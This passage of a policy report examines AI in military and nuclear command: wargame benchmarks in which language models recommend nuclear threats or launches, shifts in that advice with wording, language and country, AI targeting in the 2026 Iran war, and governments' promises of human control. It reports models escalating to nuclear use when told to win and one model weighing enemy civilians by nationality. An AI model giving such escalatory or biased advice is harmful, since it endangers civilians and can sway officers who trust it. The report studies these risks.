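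The models were less consistent than these averages suggest. The researchers repeated the same prompt each time, shuffling only the order of the options.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
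| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43 percent is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its preferred answer 85 percent of the time would repeat it five times in a row on only 44 percent of prompts. The last column is more troubling. On almost a quarter of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers.

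Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Claude refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did, even though it was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios.

Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more consistent than the models, either with one another or when asked again a week later. They also ran the models at a fairly high "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. A lower setting would probably have made the answers more alike.

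### How wording changes the advice

The models' answers in the benchmark depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, the eight models chose nuclear options an average of 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an analyst who asked a model to play North Korea could not tell how much of the difference came from doctrine and how much from the country's reputation.

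Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The language of the prompt can matter much more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last round of a game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

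When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. The language made little difference when Claude's side would otherwise lose (97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese). Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five other models launched in most runs in both languages.

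A further test suggests that the language Claude reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when told to write its analysis in English and in 37 percent when told to write it in Japanese. The Japanese analyses often mentioned the moral consequences or the millions of lives at stake, although the prompt did not. The apparently harmless instruction to write the analysis in English itself more than doubled the launch rate, from 40 percent in the English runs without it to 93 percent.

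These results only weakly support asking a model for advice in Japanese. Another Claude model translated the prompts and could have changed their tone, though this can't explain the result with the English prompt. Touchent tested only English and French among the main languages of the nuclear-armed states. The results are better evidence that a safety test in English may not apply when a Russian or Chinese headquarters uses the same model.

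Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each nation's actions for escalation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

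Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their evidence is too thin to support that conclusion, because they tested one weak model with ten runs for each change and did not measure whether the nations achieved their other aims. A low temperature also makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is sensible. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, a hawkish official could presumably increase it with a similarly short addition.

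### Whether the game causes the escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe games in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. League and Dawson expected the players to escalate, but they found ways out of the crisis, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after one side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Unlike Payne's tournament, the games also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they do not claim to know which difference from Payne's tournament mattered.

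The results for GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the studies, offer some help.

| Test | The model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Confront a rival for up to 40 turns | Level 450 or higher on 1 side of 6 |
| Payne, deadline | Hold more territory when time runs out | Level 450 or higher on 8 sides of 8 |
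| Touchent | Win in the last round, with no retaliation possible | Launch in 93–100% of answers |

The tests measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the same model went from almost never recommending nuclear use to almost always recommending it. The rate rose as the task put more weight on winning and less on what would happen afterwards. Jensen and colleagues also used a fixed menu, so a menu alone does not seem to produce frequent nuclear use. This suggests that the objective was the main cause, as League and Dawson suspected.

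The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because different models played differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, it never went beyond signalling. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but he cannot confirm this from outside the company.

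Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that models cannot learn from. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why League and Dawson's players were peaceful until they received an objective. Perhaps models learn the arguments for escalation in training, and the task determines whether they use them.

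League and Dawson propose testing this directly with a few hundred runs of a single model in one scenario. The runs would vary whether the players are given a goal and whether they choose from a menu or move freely. The larger number of runs would also help, because Payne's 21 games show that these models can reach nuclear use easily but are too few to estimate how often they would do so in another scenario.

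Newer models may behave differently. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test of some of them. In one scenario, a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians from an imminent attack by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, did not show this pattern. The scenario did not involve nuclear weapons and a personal blog is weak evidence, but the result suggests that some newer models may still treat countries differently.

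### Why unstable advice matters

An officer who asks a model for advice in a crisis will probably ask only once, and so will not see that its answers can vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If officers in five headquarters each ask it the same question, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. The recommendation will come with a fluent explanation, and people who have found a system reliable may follow it against the evidence, as participants in Tao's experiment did.

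Asking the model many times would reveal disagreement among its answers. It would also let an official who already wanted a strike keep asking until the model recommended one, then present that answer as independent analysis. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of war games run with language models and argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

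Running a model repeatedly also cannot reveal a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. Five headquarters using the same model could all agree without independently confirming the answer, as could warning sensors with a shared fault.

These risks exist even if no machine has launch authority. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could raise the risk by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The benchmark suggests that bad advice would more often be to threaten nuclear use than to launch. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and other nuclear actions, though human leaders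 might respond differently. A model that suggested matching the Soviet alert in one run out of five could have swayed Perroots's decision during Able Archer.

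## What is known about AI in military command today

Armed forces have used automated air defences for decades, and since February 2026 the United States has used AI on a large scale to help choose targets in a war. The use of these systems shows how officers treat machines when lives are at stake, which simulated crises cannot show. Nearly all of this evidence comes from conventional war, however, because governments describe their plans for AI in nuclear command but keep the systems secret.

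### Two failures in air defence

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot software had classified both planes as incoming missiles, and the crews trusted it too much.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards the ship. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Their missiles killed all 290 people on board.

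Ordering crews to trust the software more might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and ordering them to trust it less could have had the reverse effect. Neither order would help a crew decide within a few minutes whether the software is right in a particular case.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard by itself. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But catapult launches are routine, so the Navy has had plenty of chances to learn how far to trust the computer, while a missile-warning crew lacks that experience.

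### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because it had far more footage than analysts could watch. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The resulting Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an officer uses it:

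1. An image-recognition model puts a yellow box around a possible target.
2. The officer selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
3. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Officers used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

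Estimates of how much AI increases speed vary widely. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS attributed a tenfold increase to image recognition and a further fivefold increase to LLMs, while Kahn and colleagues report that the corps cut its targeting time by a factor of 100. These figures probably measure different parts of the job.

They also do not show how often the software is wrong. CSIS gives no error rates to support its statement that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour.

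### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has confirmed using a range of AI tools. The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on how well Maven performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

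It is hard to tell how much of this pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the tenfold figure looks too high. The clearer gain is that fewer staff are needed.

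Journalists also disagree about what Anthropic's model Claude did inside Maven. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped other programs work together and did not recommend targets directly. Maven's image recognition is older than any LLM, so Claude probably did not identify the targets in images. But if an officer asks Claude for the most important radar stations and gets a ranked list from the other programs, it makes little practical difference that Claude did not rank them itself.

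### How carefully people checked the targets

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Defense One lists the steps:

- Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit, such as schools.
- A specialist matches weapons to the targets.
- A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
- Planners turn the result into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for the units.

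The public accounts give the number of targets but not how long anyone spent on each. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this is a poor measure of review time, since many people work in parallel and much of the list existed before the war. The staffing figures are more worrying. Giving each of 1,000 targets one hour of one person's attention would take about 84 people working 12-hour shifts, while a cell of 20 could give each target about 14 minutes. Central Command surely had more than 20 people on the job, but a military that cuts its targeting staff because the software is fast also loses people who could check its work.

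The best-documented error happened on the first day, when American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported that at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base but was walled off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the site as a military target.

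Later reports differ on why nobody caught this:

- The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but nobody saw the note, partly because the computer systems were not connected.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting software had built-in alerts about this.
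- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the listing unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

These accounts could all be true, since a warning that a file is old need not mention that the building is now a school. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a machine's correct warning, as on the Vincennes, but to save time rather than because they distrusted it.

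Defense One concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it. That may be true of the last review before the strike, but it cannot explain the whole error, because officials had plenty of time to correct the target list before the war started. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office asks why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned about it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's part in the strike unclear.

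The Pentagon had meanwhile weakened other checks. In 2022 it started a programme to reduce civilian casualties, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). By February 2026, the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A congressional watchdog also found that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). A rule that a person must approve each strike is a weaker check if fewer people have the time and information to refuse.

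### Israeli systems in Gaza

In Gaza the Israeli military has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said officers had only seconds to decide on a target suggested by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. According to Defense One, however, the tendency to make decisions faster than they can be checked is even stronger in the Israeli military than in the American one.

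Commanders could allow strikes on anyone whom the software rates as at least 90 percent likely to be a combatant. If the ratings were accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people rated at exactly 90 percent would not be combatants, even if every officer followed the rules perfectly. More time for each decision would help only if the officer had other evidence to look at. The important human judgement is the choice of the 90 percent threshold, which a commander makes once, in advance, without knowing anything about the people it will affect. The president would make a similar choice under the American dead hand proposal.

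### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms of service restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. During contract renegotiations in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove these restrictions and permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which meant contractors had to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. President Donald Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

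Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a company openly enforcing its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was written for. The California ruling remained in effect (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic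 as supply chain risk*).

The dispute shows that a supplier's limits are a weak safeguard when the customer can go elsewhere, although it was not about nuclear weapons and Anthropic's restrictions had not kept Claude out of Maven. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide AI for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again depend on a single model. That makes sense for a military that needs reliable supplies, but models given the same crisis can recommend very different things, so replacing one with another inside a system like Maven could change the advice officers get even if policy stayed the same.

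### Nuclear command

Much less is known about AI in nuclear systems, and most of it comes from the United States. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, held a workshop with 30 officials and specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises what they said. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports what American generals said they wanted. Together they give this picture:

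| Task | Known use | What officers want |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Rule-based programs combine data from several command centres | Faster processing of much more data |
| Sending orders | None described | AI that finds the fastest and safest route for a message |
| Planning | None described | New options for the president in minutes rather than hours |
| Maintenance | None described | Prediction of faults before they occur |
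| Decision to launch | None | None; officials say a person will always decide |

The workshop participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning for some of these tasks, but could not tell whether it was considering LLMs. They knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to use AI for these tasks. Much of the nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI, so the government has time to decide where AI belongs before contractors build it in.

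Replacing the old equipment will bring nuclear command closer to the systems used in conventional war. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the modernisation has to fit with a Pentagon project to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. Maven is now a core part of that project, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. This does not mean that Maven will process nuclear warnings, but an assessment made with its help could reach nuclear commanders as ordinary intelligence, the route Shanahan warns about.

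Under some of the generals' plans, the person in the loop would have little to do. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that a human operator would be unable to tell which of many communication routes were safe, so AI would have to choose. He also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the data was right, because corrupted data could make the AI's output wrong. An operator who cannot judge the routes without AI will struggle to notice when the AI has chosen a bad one.

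General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, gave the example of a president who asks how to carry out a particular plan. Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. The extra speed would make little difference after a warning of incoming missiles, when the president would mostly rely on the black book. It would matter more in a slowly worsening war. The president could compare more alternatives, including smaller ones, but could also order a newly designed nuclear strike before advisers had time to argue against it.

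Evidence about Russia and China is thinner. Neither Russia's work on Perimeter and Poseidon nor the Chinese technical papers on combining sensor data establish that either country uses machine learning in its working nuclear command system. Secrecy is dangerous in itself. Participants in the American workshop feared it would lead states to assume the worst, for instance that a rival had connected its early-warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

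### Do officials cite their rivals' speed?

American officials often give speed as a reason to adopt AI. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered long-term funding for Maven "to maintain our data-driven decision advantage". Cooper said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, whose company sells military software, argued that a force able to cut the time between finding and hitting a target from hours to seconds makes its adversary obsolete.

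Neuman was the most direct on nuclear command. TWZ quotes him as saying that if the military ignores AI, "we're going to lose". But he then talked about how much data would need processing, and did not say that Russia or China was making nuclear decisions faster. Cotton's reasons were also mostly practical. He wanted to use data that STRATCOM would otherwise throw away, and to know the state of his forces sooner.

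These statements support the view that rivalry encourages states to adopt AI for decision support. They are much weaker evidence that rivalry leads states to delegate launch decisions to AI, a step the same officers reject. De facto delegation is easier to imagine, because an officer who adopts AI to decide faster than an enemy has a reason not to spend the time saved on checking its output.

### How conventional AI could shorten a nuclear crisis

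Targeting software like that used against Iran could be dangerous in a war between nuclear states. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran in 38 days. In a nuclear state, some such sites might also serve nuclear forces. Leaders who lost them at that rate could conclude that the attacker was trying to cut them off from their nuclear weapons, even if it only wanted to win the conventional war. Some teams in Schneider's cyber game responded to that fear by delegating launch authority.

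Mobile missiles create a similar problem. If a state has 100 truck-mounted missile launchers and its enemy finds and destroys 10 percent of the remaining launchers each day, about 48 are left after a week. If better software raises the rate to 30 percent, 49 are left after two days. The state's leader loses half the force five days sooner, even though the missiles fly no faster and no machine has authority to launch them.

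These rates are invented, and fixed buildings in Iran are far easier to hit than trucks that keep moving. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make it practical to destroy a whole force this way. But a leader might worry well before then, especially if the enemy openly planned such attacks. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop missiles before anyone fires them. It warns that AI-assisted targeting could make such attacks more tempting. The article is commentary and its prediction is speculative, but the incentive it describes is real, because if one side thinks it can find the other's launchers, the other has a reason to move or use them early.

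Some workshop participants hoped that AI would give leaders more time, but others worried that faster analysis would lead everyone to expect faster decisions. Cutting planning from a day to a few minutes gives a president more time to think only if the enemy, the generals and the president's advisers are willing to wait.

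## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. The seven use different wording, which matters because a promise about the order to launch may not cover the warning, analysis and planning that come before it. American generals most want to use AI for that earlier work.

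### The broad promise of 2022

In 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then proposed an American pledge to this effect while working at the White House. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea "weird". He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because the staff had more important things to argue about.

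In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise, quoted by the Arms Control Association, appeared in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states.

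The word "informing" extends the promise to warning crews, intelligence analysts and planners, and "executing" to the officers who send the order and turn the launch keys. But as Su and colleagues point out, states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. A government could treat software that filters out false missile tracks as critical, or as routine data processing that needs no supervision.

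The American posture review promised a human "in the loop", a term that fits warning systems poorly. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. Warning software produces an assessment rather than attacking anything, and a crew that passes on the assessment is involved whether or not anyone has checked it.

The Trump administration renewed the promise in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, but changed the wording slightly. The 2022 review required a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report requires one "for informing and executing" them. The new wording could be stricter, because it no longer exempts actions that someone considers non-critical. It could also be weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might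 now be enough. Or the drafters may have shortened the sentence without meaning to change the policy.

### A promise about the decision alone

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then a senior White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked on this for a couple of years. He considers it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

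The 2024 sentence leaves out the steps of informing and executing a decision. A Chinese computer could therefore combine the sensor data, report an attack and recommend a response without breaking the promise, as long as a person gave the order.

The sentence might even permit the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, since they argue that a president who chose the responses in peacetime has already made the decision. The 2022 wording is harder to satisfy, because in automatic mode no human would help assess the attack.

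McGuire interprets the principle as a rule about the first use of nuclear weapons. After that, he says, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. His version is narrower than the published one, because the 2022 posture review covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. If an American who helped to write the policy understands it this way, Chinese officials can hardly be sure what it rules out. Vaddi, thinking decades ahead, asks whether a president who had approved a strike option would also need to approve what each autonomous weapon hit. He says no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today.

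Congress used different wording again in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the role of the people who carry out a launch order, but it does not require anyone to check the warning that led to the order. The section is a statement of policy, and "should" is a weak word in a law, but a president cannot drop it simply by publishing a new posture review.

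### China, India, Pakistan and Russia

China went somewhat further in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. It said that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". But responsibility is different from judgement, since a leader can be responsible for a launch that software has in effect determined. An automatic launch would also be authorised if the leadership had approved it in advance.

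India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea, which repeats the broad wording of 2022. On paper, Pakistan has therefore promised more than India or China. This is mildly encouraging, since Horowitz's theory suggests that Pakistan may be more tempted to automate than states with more secure forces. North Korea would have an even stronger motive under the same theory, and it has made no promises about human control.

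Russia accepts the principle of human control but objects to most of the language that other states use for it. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "reliability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

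This objection has some merit. Su and colleagues note that one government may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop, and another a person on the loop, who only steps in to stop the machine. But Russia's own promise is no more precise. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. It is hard to see how this promise applies to Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built for use when its leaders might be dead.

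| State | Broadest promise | Does it cover warning and advice? | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions | Yes | Against |
| Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes | Against |
| Pakistan | Same wording, through the REAIM blueprint | Yes | Abstained |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role | Unclear | Against |
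| China | Human control of the decision and of weapons systems | Not explicitly | Abstained |
| India | Human control of decisions | Not explicitly | Abstained |
| Israel, North Korea | None | No | Against |

### The votes at the United Nations

The resolution in the last column was the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed it, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. This demand is broader than the 2022 promise because it covers the whole system, not only "critical" actions.

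The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding. When Mexico introduced the draft, it stressed that the resolution would create no new mechanism or process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

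On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations, six of them voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons that governments gave:

- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command.
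- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves.
- China abstained, but its reasoning was broadly similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.
- Pakistan said that the text overlooked risks outside the command system, as well as differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

The Western complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and reducing risk. But it is a weak reason to vote no, because the resolution would allow AI in nuclear command as long as people kept control. McGuire, who expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning, calls it "profoundly wrong" to describe the American pledge as a ban on AI in the command system. Russia's argument would be more persuasive if the nuclear states were discussing how to apply or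 enforce the principle of human control, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions of this among the major ones.

The votes should not be read as a rejection of human control. France and Britain voted against a resolution whose preamble approvingly quotes their own promise. The United States also voted no, but renewed its promise within six months. India abstained, but Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same basic conviction in India's statement as in the resolution.

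The American vote may have had more to do with the United Nations than with nuclear weapons. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that American diplomats called it "a gross violation of national sovereignty" for the UN to try to decide how AI develops. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects this position with President Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. Rivalry seems to have made the United States less willing to accept international rules, even on a point where it already agreed with the other side.

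That general resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a plan to develop rules by 2028. Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

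The 2025 nuclear resolution also put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for its 2026 session. The countries pressing hardest for a rule have no nuclear weapons. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

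Some governments worry about endorsing human control at all. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for the nuclear resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". A launch under human control can still be unwise, and none of the national promises extends the few minutes a president has to decide.

### Why nobody can check

Rivals can count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs, but the photographs cannot show whether software waits for a person's approval. That might depend on a single setting, which an operator could change an hour after an inspector had left.

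A proper inspection would also expose a state's command system to the rivals most interested in disabling it. That could create the same fear that led some teams in Schneider's cyber game to delegate launch authority, so an inspection meant to confirm human control might give the state a reason to abandon that control.

Vaddi calls the way each country is integrating AI into its military "obviously a well-kept secret". SIPRI (2026) had to rely heavily on technical journals, news stories and industry reports to compare the use of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, because official positions were so unclear. These sources can show what engineers are studying, but they are a poor guide to what warning crews see on their screens.

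China and the United States could sign the same commitment to human control of "nuclear command, control and communications" and still disagree about whether it applied to an early-warning satellite. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces.

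De facto delegation is harder still to detect, because it breaks none of the narrower promises. Participants in Tao's experiment who launched a nuclear strike on the AI's bad advice made the decision themselves, as the Biden-Xi statement requires. The duty officer who alerted American bombers in June 1980 was also a human in the loop, although his instructions left him nothing to decide. An inspector with full access to either setting would have found a person in the required role. To establish whether that person was exercising judgement, the inspector would need evidence about their training, the time they had and their access to the raw data, and the governments have promised one another nothing specific about any of these.

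### What an unverifiable promise can still do

Mennesson and Harjani argue that even a non-binding resolution creates expectations about responsible conduct. They infer from the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear states that those governments wanted to guard against such expectations. This inference is plausible for Russia, which objects to undefined terms in agreements for much the same reason, but weaker for the United States, which was opposing UN resolutions on AI more generally.

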